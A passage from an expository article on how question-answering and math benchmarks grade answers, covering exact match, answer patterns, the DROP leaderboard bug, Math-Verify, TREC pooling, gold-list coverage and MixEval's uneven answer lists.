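|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 50.3% | "citizens" and "ordinary citizens" | Wording |
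| List-style question | 20.6% | "the United States Postal Service" as a government monopoly | Mostly missing |
| Different granularity | 15.0% | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" | Either |
| Ambiguous question or wrong gold answer | 14% | "Mestizos" as Mexico's largest ethnic group, where the gold answer was "K'iche" | Missing |

Most list-style questions involve answers missing from the gold list, but the group also includes two-part questions, where a correct answer may simply reword the gold answer. For a question about the Canadian Pacific Railway, "Started in 1881 and finished in 1885" rewords the gold answer "between 1881 and 1885".

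A correct answer can be more or less specific than the gold answer. A grader can infer that "1960" is right from the gold answer "July 4, 1960", but can't confirm "July 4, 1960" from the gold answer "1960". Places raise the same problem. Kamalloo and colleagues accept both "Camping World Stadium" and "Orlando, Florida" as the place where the Citrus Bowl was held, but a grader given only one of them must know where the stadium is to accept the other.

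About half of the false rejections were clearly due to wording, up to about a third were due to missing answers, and the rest could be either. These are shares of distinct answers, not of lost points, so an unlisted answer that eight systems gave counts the same as a long sentence that only InstructGPT wrote.

Even the half that differs only in wording varies in several ways, and string rules handle some much better than others. The next table shows scores for pairs from the same study, all of which exact match rejects.

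| Type of difference | The two forms | Token F1 | One inside the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within an explanation | "1995" / "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" | 0.25 | Yes |
| Words added or dropped | "Gospel of Luke" / "in the Gospel of Luke" | 0.86 | Yes |
| Forms of a name | "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" / "B. R. Ambedkar" | 0.33 | No |
| Synonyms | "a virtual reality simulator" / "a virtual reality world" | 0.67 | No |
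| More elaborate answer | "Typically, no" / "not required in all jurisdictions" | 0.00 | No |
| Punctuation | "s-block" / "s block" | 0.00 | No |

Two-way containment handles the first two types, which made up 10.1% and 11.4% of the 493. The first share would probably be higher today, since ten of the twelve systems in the study were built to give short answers and chat models usually write sentences. The second type still causes problems in current work. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) notes that some gold answers begin with a preposition that correct responses leave out. It therefore uses containment as well as exact match and points out any case where the two lead to different conclusions.

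The other four types are harder. The synonyms score 0.67, the same as the wrong date, so no cut-off on token F1 can separate the two. In the last row, normalisation deletes the hyphen and turns "s-block" into "sblock", so the two forms no longer share a word.

### Gold answers written as patterns

A gold answer written as a regular expression can match more wordings. The pattern `july? 4(th)?,? 1960` makes the "y", the "th" and the comma optional, so it matches eight strings if case is ignored. It still doesn't match "4 July 1960", because whoever writes the pattern has to anticipate each variation.

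Kamalloo and colleagues tested this approach on CuratedTREC 2002, which has 444 questions from a competition held that year and uses patterns of this kind as gold answers. They ran the seven of their systems that needed no further training for this dataset, and annotators judged the 1,872 distinct answers in the same way as before.

Scoring with the patterns ranked the systems in the same order as the annotators' grades, except for the two versions of InstructGPT. But the pattern scores were 9.9 points too low on average, which was enough to change the main result. The best system from the 2002 competition, at 88.1%, beat all seven modern systems when they were scored with the patterns, but both versions of InstructGPT beat it, by 1.9 and 2.9 points, when the annotators graded them. The annotators only re-graded the modern systems, though, so the patterns may have rejected some of the 2002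 system's correct answers too.

The better ranking is only partly due to the patterns. An earlier manual review had removed ambiguous and outdated questions from the set, and such questions caused some of the false rejections in NQ-open. The seven systems also form only 21 pairs, compared with 66 in the first study.

### How a full stop spoiled the DROP scores

Numbers should be easier to grade than phrases, because a program can check that "10" and "10.0" have the same value. DROP, a benchmark of questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic on a passage of text, includes such a check. When Hugging Face added DROP to its public ranking of open models in late 2023, most models scored below 10 out of 100 on DROP's version of F1, including many that did well on the ranking's other tests.

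Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* post on the failure identifies two faults. One was in the normalisation. Suppose the gold answer is 10, and the model writes "10", then two line breaks, then "Passage:" and some more text. The program handled this as follows:

1. It split the response into pieces at certain separators, such as hyphens. Line breaks were not among them, so "10", the line breaks and "Passage:" stayed together as one piece.
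2. It converted every piece that it could read as a number to a standard form. The gold answer became "10.0". The piece that began with "10" wasn't a number, so it stayed as it was.
3. It cleaned up the remaining white space, which finally separated "10" from "passage".
4. It compared the words. "10" and "10.0" are different strings, so the correct answer didn't match.

A step meant to make different ways of writing a number match had made identical numbers differ.

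The other fault was the choice of stop character. The software ended each model's output at the first full stop, so an answer of "12.25" came out as "12". Researchers examined the results of five models and found no correct answers to questions with decimal answers.

Counting everything up to the first full stop as the answer also penalised models for following the prompt. The prompt contained solved examples, and the better models imitated them by giving their answer and then starting to invent the next passage. The extra words lowered the answer's F1, so some of the stronger models scored lower than weaker ones.

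Hugging Face tried cutting the stored outputs at the first line break instead. The new scores agreed well with the models' results on other tests, but this couldn't bring back the missing decimals. A full repair would have required new scoring code, because the software closely followed DROP's official code, and then an expensive rerun of more than half of the examples. Hugging Face removed DROP from the ranking rather than make that repair.

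GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had the same problem as DROP. The same ranking used a colon as its stop character, which Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* says unfairly lowered the scores of many wordy models. Models that don't stop still cause errors too. In the experiments for *Not One Belief*, Llama 3 8B ran past the end of its turn and repeated its answer, and the containment rule missed answers that were joined to the marker for the next turn. Cutting the text at that marker changed 9–19% of the model's labels in one part of the study.

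### Checking mathematics by symbolic rules

Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, a program released in 2025, uses the rules of algebra to check in three steps whether two mathematical answers are equal.

The program first searches for the answer using text patterns, from the most specific to the most general. If a pattern matches in several places, the program tries the last match first. It then converts the answer into an expression for SymPy, a software library for algebra, removing units, fixing common typing errors and turning "10%" into 0.1.

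Finally it compares this expression with the gold answer. It checks whether the two are the same string or have the same structure, as a + b and b + a do. For numbers, it checks whether the values agree within a set rounding tolerance, which lets 0.333333 match 1/3. It can also subtract one expression from the other and simplify. If the gold answer is 14 + 7√2 and a model writes 7(2 + √2), the calculation is

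7(2 + √2) − (14 + 7√2) = 14 + 7√2 − 14 − 7√2 = 0

so the two are equal. Sets, matrices and inequalities have their own rules. For example, the program recognises that {1,3} ∪ {2,4} is the same set as {1,2,3,4}, and that a < 2 means the same as 2 > a. One gold answer can therefore cover an unlimited number of wordings, which no list of strings could do.

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) shows what the leaderboard's older answer checker missed. The leaderboard's math test had 1,324 hard problems, and models had to end each response with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The old checker found no answer in "So it's 1/9" (with the fraction in mathematical notation), couldn't parse "100%", and treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different.

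Hugging Face re-scored all 3,751 submitted models. On average, each was credited with solving 61 more problems, which raised its score by 4.66 points. DeepSeek's models almost tripled their scores, because they usually put their answers in a box and the old checker couldn't extract boxed answers. The Qwen models' scores more than doubled. The top four places in the overall ranking stayed the same, but some models rose by 200 places or more.

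### What symbolic checkers still get wrong

The errors that remain are mostly rejections of correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested Math-Verify on one model's answers to four sets of mathematics problems, using GPT-4o's judgments as the standard. At least 99% of the answers Math-Verify accepted were correct, but it accepted only 94–95% of the correct answers on three of the sets and 88% on the fourth. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that Math-Verify can go wrong on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers. *TinyV* (2025) lists correct answers that another rule-based checker rejected even though they differed from the reference answer only by a space, as in "f(x) = 2 x", or by a plus sign in front of an infinity symbol.

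In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 gold answers in ways that could not change their value, to find out which differences cause the most trouble. Every rejection was therefore a mistake, and nobody had to judge any answers. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of the four were Math-Verify with different settings, which accepted 79.9% by default and 53.8% when set to read only plain expressions.

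White space and punctuation caused 93% of the failures with the default settings. Math-Verify accepted ½ in mathematical notation, but not when a full stop followed it.

Models don't produce every kind of rewrite equally often, so these figures don't mean that a benchmark loses a fifth of its correct answers. This is probably also why Math-Verify did so much better on real responses. The figures don't rank the checkers fairly either, because Xin scored each one only on the kinds of answer it is meant to handle. The checker that scored 95.2% was a simple string cleaner that rejected every rewrite involving sets or unreduced fractions, which were left out of its score.

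Loosening a mathematical check can also let in wrong answers. One of Xin's four checkers accepted any number within 0.01% of the gold answer, so it accepted 10,001 when the gold answer was 10,000. When Xin changed whole-number answers by one, this checker rejected all the changed answers if the gold answer was below 10,000 and accepted all of them if it was 10,000 or more, while the other three checkers rejected every wrong answer.

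Symbolic rules also work much worse outside mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that rule-based checkers accept on average 86–93% of correct answers to mathematics problems, but only 35–58% on general science questions. A science answer may be a phrase or the name of a process, which algebra can't compare.

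## How gold lists are made and which answers they leave out

Looser string rules and symbolic checks help only when the gold list already has the model's answer in some other wording. The answer "Jicheng" can be marked correct only if somebody put Jicheng on the list, which depends on how the benchmark's makers collected answers. They can ask one annotator to mark an answer in a passage, ask several annotators to answer independently, copy alternative names from a database, or have people judge the answers that existing systems give.

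### Four sources of gold answers

An annotator marking answers in an article about Beijing might highlight the word "Peking". The gold list then contains only that string. It leaves out any rewording and any name that appears only in other articles.

*XOR QA* (Asai, Kasai and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways annotators miss answers. The search may not find an article that has the answer, or the annotator may overlook the answer in an article that the search found. Giving annotators more articles makes failed searches rarer, but it also gives them more to read, so they overlook more answers.

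The study also shows how much a narrow search can miss. In TyDi QA, a dataset of questions by native speakers of several languages, annotators had looked for answers in the language of the question and found a short answer to 50% of the questions across seven languages. Asai and colleagues translated unanswered questions into English and had annotators search English Wikipedia as well, which raised the share to 72%. In Bengali it rose from 42% to 82%. A narrow search can also miss further answers to a question that already has a gold answer, and nobody is likely to notice because the question doesn't look unanswered.

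Several annotators who answer independently will differ in wording and detail. For the flag question, one might write "July 4, 1960" and another "1960", so both go on the list. But annotators who read the same passage will all miss a fact that isn't in it. Those who answer from memory will mostly give the best-known answer, so if five people are asked for an old name of Beijing, all five might well write "Peking".

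Databases such as Wikidata store alternative names, or aliases, for people, places and things. A program can link gold answers to their database entries and copy the aliases for thousands of questions with little work. This is a good way to get spellings like "Pekin", although the number of aliases per question varies widely between datasets. However, an alias of a gold answer can be wrong for a particular question. Peking and Beijing are names for the same city, so careless copying could make "Beijing" a gold answer to the question of what Beijing was previously called. Aliases also do little for answers such as explanations, which usually have no database entry.

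The last method is to collect answers from several systems and have people judge them. Kamalloo and colleagues did this with 12 systems and added every accepted answer to the NQ-open gold lists. This method picks up answers that no annotator would have thought of, in the wordings that systems use. But the list can still lack correct answers that none of those systems gave, so a new system can be marked wrong for giving one.

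### Why answers are harder to reuse than documents

Researchers ran into this problem more than 25 years ago at TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises. TREC had already produced test collections for document search. Each is a fixed set of documents and queries, with human judgments of which documents are relevant to which query. Researchers can use it to score a new search system without hiring anyone to judge its results.

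In 1999 TREC added a question-answering track. Systems had to return a short piece of text containing the answer and the identifier of a supporting document, and human assessors judged the responses. Voorhees and Tice (2000), in *Building a Question Answering Test Collection*, examined whether the methods for evaluating document search would also work for question answering. The assessors sometimes had legitimate disagreements about whether a response answered the question, but these had little effect on how the systems compared.

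Reusing judgments was a more basic problem. Every document has an identifier, so once an assessor has judged a document, a program can apply that judgment to any later system that returns it. Answers have no identifiers, so if assessors accepted "Vesuvius" as the volcano that destroyed Pompeii and a new system returns "Mt. Vesuvius", a program has to work out whether the difference matters. According to TREC's *Question Answering Collections*, different systems very seldom return exactly the same string, so the program would have to do this constantly.

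TREC describes answer patterns as a "partial solution". After assessors judged a year's responses, someone used the answers in those responses to write regular expressions for each question. For the Pompeii question, a pattern as short as `vesuvius` would match "Vesuvius", "Mt. Vesuvius" and "Mount Vesuvius". CuratedTREC, which Kamalloo and colleagues re-graded, uses such patterns as its gold answers.

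Matching an answer against a pattern doesn't check whether the document supports the answer. Lin (2005), in *Evaluation of Resources for Question Answering Evaluation*, describes a question about the first black heavyweight champion. The answer "Jack Johnson" is correct, but the document returned with it only mentions Johnson in passing and doesn't say he was the first. An assessor would mark the response as unsupported, but it would still match the pattern.

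NIST therefore also released a list of the documents that assessors had accepted as support. Researchers used the patterns and the list to calculate a lenient score, which required only that an answer match a pattern, and a strict score, which also required its document to be on the list. They published comparisons that used these resources as a test collection, although NIST had never meant them to serve as one.

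### Lin's tests on systems outside the pool

Lin had reason to doubt these comparisons because many correct answers and supporting documents never entered the pool that assessors judged. In document search, each system typically contributed its top 100 results per query, but in question answering in 2002 and 2003, each system contributed only one response per question. Most systems were also weak. At TREC 2004, the median score was zero on 92.2% of the factual questions. The 2002 and 2003 lists averaged about four supporting documents per question.

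To see how much was missing, a person found answers in the documents by hand for the first 100 questions of the 2002 set. Apart from differences of opinion, these answers should have scored 1.0, but their strict score was 0.53.

Lin then simulated new systems by removing old ones from the pool. For each run, meaning a set of answers that a team had submitted, he deleted the documents that only that team had contributed and recalculated the run's strict score. The scores always fell, and better runs lost more. The best run of 2003 dropped from 0.649 to 0.446, which would have moved it from first place to seventh. If its developers had built the same system a year later and scored it with the released files, they would have concluded that it was ordinary.

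This would matter less if every new system lost the same amount, because researchers could still compare new systems. Lin tested this by removing the contributions of two runs at a time and checking whether the strict score still ranked the two in the same order as the official human scores.

| | TREC 2002 | TREC 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 67 | 75 |
| Pairs in the wrong order, full document list | 192 | 154 |
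| Of these, pairs more than 0.05 apart | 38 | 13 |
| Pairs in the wrong order, both runs' contributions removed | 230 | 245 |
| Of these, pairs more than 0.05 apart | 48 | 49 |

In 2002, a gap of 0.05 in the official score was enough to say with confidence that one run was better than another, and Lin assumed the same for 2003. Removing the two runs added only ten serious reversals in 2002, because the strict score already produced many errors with the full list. The effect was much clearer in 2003, when serious reversals rose from 13 to 49, including one between two runs 0.262 apart.

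These experiments shortened the list of documents but did not change the patterns, so they measure the effect of missing supporting documents more than that of missing answers. The re-grading of CuratedTREC comes closer to testing the patterns, because none of the seven modern systems had contributed to them. The scores were too low there as well.

In a follow-up published in 2006, Lin and a colleague repeated the removal experiment on the 2002 runs, this time scoring only whether the supporting document was on the list. The best run lost 31 points and fell from first place to third. They then tried to build a better collection by hand, working backwards from known answers. For the Pompeii question, whose answer was Vesuvius, they retrieved and read every document that contained both names, 28 out of about a million.

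They did this for 110 questions, examining 6,009 documents, and found an average of about 17 supporting documents per question, compared with 3.7 on NIST's list for the same questions. The work took about 230 hours, or roughly two hours per question. When they ranked the original TREC runs with the new judgments, Kendall's tau between the resulting ranking and the one from NIST's list was 0.87. NIST's list was therefore fairly good at comparing the systems that had contributed to it, despite having less than a quarter of the supporting documents, but it was unreliable for other systems.

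Working backwards only finds more support for known answers. A search for "Beijing" and "Peking" could turn up hundreds of documents without adding Jicheng to the list. Lin recognised this limit in the earlier paper, noting that nobody can predict every variation of an answer such as Nigeria's population, which journalists round differently.

### Unjudged results in document search

Document search seemed to avoid this problem for years. Studies in the 1990s and 2000s found that pools of 100 results per system could be used to rank new systems fairly, even though scoring programs normally count any unjudged document as irrelevant. That assumption works as long as new systems mostly find the same documents as old ones.

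Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Rank1*, found a clear case where it failed. Rank1 is a family of re-rankers, models that put the documents found by a first search in a better order. Unlike most earlier re-rankers, it reasons in text about each document before judging it. It did surprisingly badly on a TREC collection from 2019. The researchers then judged for themselves the documents in the top ten results that were unjudged or had counted against a model. The scores below are nDCG@10, which rewards a system for putting relevant documents near the top of its first ten results.

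| Re-ranker | Original score | Score after new judgments | Top ten already judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank1 32B | 66.0 | 80.1 | 81.9% |
| Rank1 7B | 66.1 | 78.6 | 83.5% |
| RankLlama 7B | 76.2 | 76.9 | 96.1% |
| MonoT5 3B | 72.0 | 74.8 | 91.2% |

Rank1 7B scored 10.1 points below RankLlama 7B with the original judgments and 1.7 points above it with the new ones. Most of the previously unjudged documents were relevant, including 86.8% of those returned by the 14-billion-parameter version of Rank1. Rank1's developers made the new judgments, so an independent check would be useful, especially for the small lead. The original deficit is harder to defend, because the original scoring counted roughly one in six of Rank1 7B's top results as irrelevant without anyone reading them.

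Other researchers ran into the same problem with TREC's official judgments from 2019 to 2021. In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026), Rank1 again scored poorly, and the paper gives unjudged relevant documents as the likely reason. The paper also tested re-rankers as replacements for human assessors. Each tended to give the highest scores to its own results and those of related models, so using a model to judge the missing documents can introduce a new bias.

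The gaps are larger where systems have more freedom in what they return. In *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections*, Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues (2025) studied conversational search, where two systems can interpret the same request differently. They removed one team's contributions at a time from two collections, which left an average of about 18.6 of the team's documents unjudged in one collection and 7.6 in the other. Many were irrelevant and would have earned no credit anyway, but in some cases as many as eight were relevant.

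Search researchers at least have a simple way to detect the problem. *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025) warns that a new system's score becomes too uncertain when its top ten results include unjudged documents. *NeuCLIRBench* (2025), a collection for searches in several languages, asks users to report the share of each system's top 20 results that people have judged. If that share drops sharply for a new system, researchers need more judgments to tell whether its score is fair.

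A question-answering benchmark could report a similar figure. Suppose people have judged 90% of an old model's distinct answers and 60% of a new one's. Exact match treats the unjudged answers of both models as wrong, but the new model has four times as many of them. Readers who saw these percentages would have reason not to trust a small difference between the two scores, though they still wouldn't know how many of the unjudged answers are correct.

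### Answers that more aliases cannot supply

Adding more aliases to the gold list would cover "Pekin", but many missing answers are not aliases of anything already there, so benchmark makers have to deal with them in other ways.

Some questions have more than one reading. In AmbigQA, a task from 2020, a system must find every plausible answer to a question and rewrite the question for each answer so that it has only one reading. The AmbigNQ dataset, built for this task, covers 14,042 questions from NQ-open. The AmbigQA paper concluded that more than half of NQ-open's questions were ambiguous.

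*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines ambiguity more narrowly. A question is ambiguous only if it has two valid answers that can't both be true under a single reading. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi and Atlanta are capitals of different Georgias. "Where is the Colosseum?" has several valid answers but isn't ambiguous, because the Colosseum is in Rome, Italy and Europe at once. AmbigNQ labels a question about the location of the oldest bristlecone pine as ambiguous because the answers include a peak, a state and a country, but these answers are compatible, so the question isn't ambiguous by this definition.

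Lee and colleagues relabelled 1,679 AmbigNQ questions and found that 414, about a quarter, were ambiguous in this sense. Another 1,254 could be answered with one fact or a limited set of facts, and 11 were open-ended. These questions may not be typical of NQ-open, so the result doesn't show that only a quarter of NQ-open is ambiguous. Part of the difference between this share and "more than half" comes from how ambiguity is defined.

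The distinction affects how to repair a gold list. For the Colosseum question, the makers can add "Italy" if they accept vague answers. For the Georgia question, adding aliases won't help because Atlanta isn't another name for Tbilisi, so they have to either accept both readings or rewrite the question.

Open-ended questions, such as the study's example "How should I organize my desk?", are a bigger problem for gold lists because no finite list can hold all their answers. Such questions were rare in the AmbigNQ sample, but they made up 948 of the 1,013 questions that Lee and colleagues took from Dolly-15K, a collection of written instructions for training chat models. A gold list that works tolerably for trivia may therefore be useless for the kinds of requests people make of chatbots. Some trivia questions also have very long lists of answers, such as the request in NQ-open for an example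 of a government monopoly.

Other answers go out of date. One Russian question in *XOR QA* asks for the average wage in the city of Krasnodar today. Its gold answer, 21,742 roubles, comes from a Wikipedia passage the annotators found. A model that gave the correct current figure would get no credit, while one that repeated the old figure would get full marks. Adding the current figure to the gold list would help only until the wage changed again, and keeping the old one would still reward an outdated answer. The dataset's makers could instead put a date in the question.

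Finally, the gold answer may be wrong. TREC's documents gave at least two different heights for Mount Everest, from different surveys. Lin points out that the assessors' guidelines did not account for factual errors in the documents, so an assessor would accept both heights even though one is more accurate. Pooling more answers makes this problem worse because each new document can contain another error. If the only gold answer is wrong, its aliases are also wrong.

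### Pooling by machine

Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *A²Search*, built an automatic version of pooling to find valid answers missing from gold lists. They took 49,938 training questions from three datasets. One was Natural Questions, the source of NQ-open, and the other two, MuSiQue and 2Wiki, have questions that require several facts. The method has four steps:

1. Five models that can search Wikipedia each answer every question 16 times, for a total of about 4 million attempts.
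2. A language model removes the answers that mean the same as the gold answer, and a program removes exact duplicates.
3. Four other language models read the evidence behind each remaining answer and vote on whether it supports the answer.
4. A language model groups the accepted answers by meaning, so that "five" and "5" count as one answer with an alias, while a different answer gets its own group.

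The method found at least one alternative answer for 19.0% of the questions. In MuSiQue the share was 27.6%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the fact that different chains of reasoning can legitimately reach different answers. They also point out that missing answers harm training as well as benchmark scores, because a model rewarded for matching the gold answer gets no reward for the alternatives and learns to avoid them.

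The 19.0% depends on what the language models accepted as evidence rather than on a human count. It also leaves out some questions by design. If none of a model's 16 attempts at a question matches the gold answer, the method discards them all because it assumes the model can't answer the question. That assumption is usually reasonable, but it fails when the gold answer is wrong. Even if all five models answered such a question correctly every time, the method would discard all 80 attempts and keep the wrong gold answer.

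### How coverage depends on the model

A small calculation shows how much a list can miss even when every annotator gives a correct answer. Suppose a question has several correct forms, and an annotator gives form i with probability pᵢ. The chance that one annotator doesn't give it is 1 − pᵢ. If m annotators answer independently, the chance that none of them gives it is (1 − pᵢ)ᵐ, so the chance that form i is on the list is

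1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵐ

Now suppose that when a model answers correctly, it gives form i with probability qᵢ. Weighting each form by how often the model uses it gives the expected coverage:

C = Σ qᵢ (1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵐ)

As an illustration, let the annotators answer the Beijing question with "Peking" 60% of the time, "Jicheng" 25%, "Pekin" 10% and "Yanjing" 5%. These numbers are invented. The calculation counts each form separately, as exact match does, so "Pekin" isn't covered by "Peking". If a model answers with the same probabilities as the annotators and there is only one annotator, coverage is

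0.60² + 0.25² + 0.10² + 0.05² = 0.435

or 43.5%. A second model has the same probabilities in reverse order, so it says "Yanjing" 60% of the time and "Peking" only 5%. All its answers are correct too, but its coverage is 11%.

| Annotators | Model that answers like the annotators | Model with the probabilities reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.5% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 63.7% | 19.2% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 36.4% |
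| 20 | 96.9% | 75.4% |

Five annotators cover most of the first model's answers but little more than a third of the second's. The second model would need 28 annotators to reach the same coverage as the first. Real benchmarks seldom have nearly that many, and even five reference answers per question were too few in EfficientQA, a question-answering competition.

A better grader would narrow the gap but not close it. If the grader treats "Pekin" and "Peking" as one answer, coverage with five annotators rises to 90.0% for the first model and 51.1% for the second. The list still misses almost half of the second model's correct answers, mostly because that model often gives a name that few annotators would give.

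The formula also shows that adding annotators can be a waste of money. If they all read the same passage and it doesn't mention Yanjing, then pᵢ for Yanjing is 0, and so is its chance of getting on the list, however many annotators there are. The makers would need other passages or other people. In pooling, people judge every answer given by a set of systems and add the correct ones to the list. The list then covers 100% of those systems' correct answers, but its coverage of a new system's correct answers depends on how similar that system is to the pooled ones.

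A gold list's coverage therefore depends on which model is being graded. If both models in the example were right on 80% of similar questions, exact match with a gold list from five annotators would give one a score of about 67% and the other about 29%.

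## How uneven gold lists distort scores across benchmark splits

Coverage also changes when the gold lists differ, even if the model stays the same. Lists often differ between splits of the same dataset because benchmark makers usually spend more on test questions than on training questions.

*NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber et al., 2021) reports that one annotator answered each of NQ-open's roughly 88,000 training questions, while five answered each of its roughly 4,000 development questions. Suppose a model answers 80% of both sets correctly. If coverage is the same as in the invented Beijing example, 43.5% with one annotator and 83.7% with five, exact match would give the model about 35% on the training questions and 67% on the development questions.

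The real gap is probably much smaller, because annotators who read the same article often highlight the same words. In *What's in a Name?*, Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021) counted an average of 1.74 gold answers per question in the part with five annotators.

Even a small gap in the number of gold answers between splits can mislead researchers. Si and colleagues set aside a tenth of the training questions for development and used the original development questions as their test set, because the official test set is not public. A model can then score higher on the test than it did during development without answering any better, because the test questions have more gold answers. On the questions it trained on, however, a model that has memorised the single gold string will repeat it, so the missing alternatives don't lower its score.

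Even five annotators leave out many correct answers. Min and colleagues had three people rate the answers of eight systems in the EfficientQA competition, whose questions also had up to five gold answers each. Counting an answer as correct when at least two raters called it "definitely correct" raised scores by 5.7 to 13.5 points over exact match. The organisers then examined 50 questions on which exact match had rejected an answer that the raters accepted. In 60% of them, the rejected answer meant the same as the gold answer, as with "about 930 BCE" and "around 930 BCE".

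### The same repair on three datasets

To compare datasets, Si and colleagues added aliases to the gold answers in each one. They used all the aliases listed in Freebase, a large database of people, places and things. For Sun Life Stadium, these included Joe Robbie Stadium and Pro Player Park. For TriviaQA, they instead used Wikipedia aliases that the dataset's makers had already released. They then scored the same models against the original lists and the longer ones.

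| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gold answers, original lists | 1.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average gold answers, with aliases | 13.04 | 14.03 | 5.60 |
| Share of gold answers that had aliases | 72% | 88% | 32% |
| Exact match, original lists | 34.9% | 49.9% | 18.9% |
| Exact match, with aliases | 36.4% | 54.7% | 19.6% |
| Gain in points | 1.5 | 4.8 | 0.7 |

With the original gold lists, the models scored 15.0 points higher on TriviaQA than on Natural Questions. With aliases added, the gap was 18.3 points, although the models' answers were the same. The 15.0-point gap therefore reflects differences in the gold lists as well as in the difficulty of the questions.

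The length of a gold answer list is a poor predictor of how much it helps. The lists for Natural Questions and TriviaQA grew by similar amounts, but the gain on TriviaQA was three times as large. An extra entry changes a score only if a model gives that answer, and many aliases are names that hardly anyone uses.

The source of the aliases also affects scores. In a separate comparison on TriviaQA, Freebase aliases raised exact match from 49.3% to 51.8%, while Wikipedia aliases raised it to 54.1%. Si and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to Wikipedia's titles matching more of the gold answers.

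These gains reflect only part of what the original lists missed. When Kamalloo and colleagues had people grade answers to NQ-open, the DPR system gained 13 points. Si and colleagues' system, which used DPR's search component, gained only 1.5 points from aliases on the same dataset. The two studies used different samples and different versions of the system, so the comparison is rough, but aliases clearly recovered only a small part of the points lost to incomplete lists.

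### Why aliases suit names better than other answers

Adding an alias is safe when a question asks about a person, place or thing and any of its names would be a correct answer. Most trivia questions are like this, and 93% of TriviaQA's answers are named entities. More of SQuAD's answers are phrases, numbers or parts of sentences, so aliases can help less there.

An alias for a gold answer may not answer the question. One SQuAD question asks for the semi-official nickname of Everton Football Club, and the gold answer is "the people's club". The database lists "Everton F.C." as an alias, so a grader using the longer gold list would accept the club's ordinary name as its nickname. For another question, with the answer 3, the alias "III" matched a passage about the "APG III system", a classification of plants, where it was only part of the name. A few aliases were database errors, such as "France"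 for "Paris".

Si and colleagues checked the aliases by hand in two ways. They first took 50 answers from each dataset that were marked wrong under the original lists but right with aliases. They judged 48 correct on Natural Questions, all 50 on TriviaQA and 47 on SQuAD. They found "Rufus" debatable as the singer of "Tell Me Something Good", where the gold answer was "Rufus and Chaka Khan". Chaka Khan was a member of Rufus, so the answer is at least partly right.

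The second check gave a much worse result for SQuAD. In training, the researchers had also treated any retrieved passage that contained an alias as containing the answer. They looked at 50 such passages from each dataset, none of which contained an original gold answer, and judged the new answer correct in 48 cases for Natural Questions, 41 for TriviaQA and only 31 for SQuAD. In ten of SQuAD's 16 wrong cases, as with the Everton question, the question asks for one particular name and the alias is a different one. Si and colleagues suspect that this happens because people wrote SQuAD's questions from Wikipedia paragraphs. The opening paragraph of an article often gives several names for its subject, and asking for one of them makes an easy question.

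The two checks are compatible. In the first, a model had to give the alias as its answer, and models seldom answer a question about a nickname with the ordinary name. In the second, the alias only had to appear somewhere in a passage. The lists did contain wrong aliases, but the first result shows that they did little harm to the scores of the models tested. They would give more undeserved credit to a model that tended to repeat names from the question.

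The effects of training on the aliases fit this pattern. Scored against the original lists, the retrained models gained 0.9 points on Natural Questions and 0.1 on TriviaQA, but lost 0.6 on SQuAD.

### How MixEval combines lists of different quality

A benchmark built from many datasets puts all of these lists into one score. Ni and colleagues built MixEval to resemble the questions people ask online while keeping the fixed answers of older benchmarks. They first trained a language model to find questions on web pages and collected about 2 million. A program then matches each sampled web question q with the most similar question in a pool of 18 benchmarks:

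b = argmax S(q, b′), where b′ ranges over the questions in the pool.

S is the similarity between two questions. To calculate it, the program turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and takes the dot product of the two lists. The program also limits the length of any passage that comes with a question.

This formula doesn't take the gold list into account. A question with one misspelled gold answer is as likely to enter MixEval as a question on the same topic with a carefully written list. Each source's share of the questions depends on what people ask online and on the size of the source, so a dataset can have a large weight in the final score even if its gold lists are poor.

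The quality varies a great deal. In MixEval's released free-form questions, the gold lists run from 1 entry to 211. A few examples show why the number of entries is a poor guide to coverage:

| Question, shortened | Source | Gold list | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of *L.A. Confidential* | TriviaQA | "JAMES ELROY" | Exact match rejects the correct spelling, "James Ellroy" |
| Vitamin whose lack causes beriberi | TriviaQA | Six forms of "B1" | "Thiamine" and "vitamin B1" are missing |
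| Hand in which the Statue of Liberty holds its torch | TriviaQA | Seven entries, including "Right" and "Rights ethics" | "Right hand" is missing, and "Rights ethics" is wrong |
| Length of a power cut at a football game | DROP | "eight-minute", twice | Exact match rejects "eight minutes" |
| Which of two cities has the lower average temperature in April | DROP | Both cities | Either answer gets full marks |

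Under exact match, the six entries for beriberi reduce to three different strings, one of which no model is likely to write. SQuAD's normalisation turns "B-1", "B.1" and "B1" into "b1", and makes two entries that include the word "disambiguation" identical. DROP's lists have a similar problem because they often repeat an answer that several people gave. One question has four gold answers, all of them "9117".

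### What the two MixEval parsers disagreed about

Ni and colleagues compared their rule parser with GPT-3.5 Turbo on dozens of chat models. On multiple-choice questions, the results differed mainly because of how each method extracted the answer. One example in their instructions for GPT-3.5 is a response that gives "B." and then adds a made-up question with four options. A program that looks for the last letter would extract the wrong one.

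Better extraction can solve that problem, but it can't fix uneven gold lists, which Ni and colleagues partly blamed for the larger differences on free-form questions. Uneven lists can also make a rule parser's errors vary from model to model. A list with only one name for a person favours models that use that name, while a list with 50 names may include the names that all the models use.

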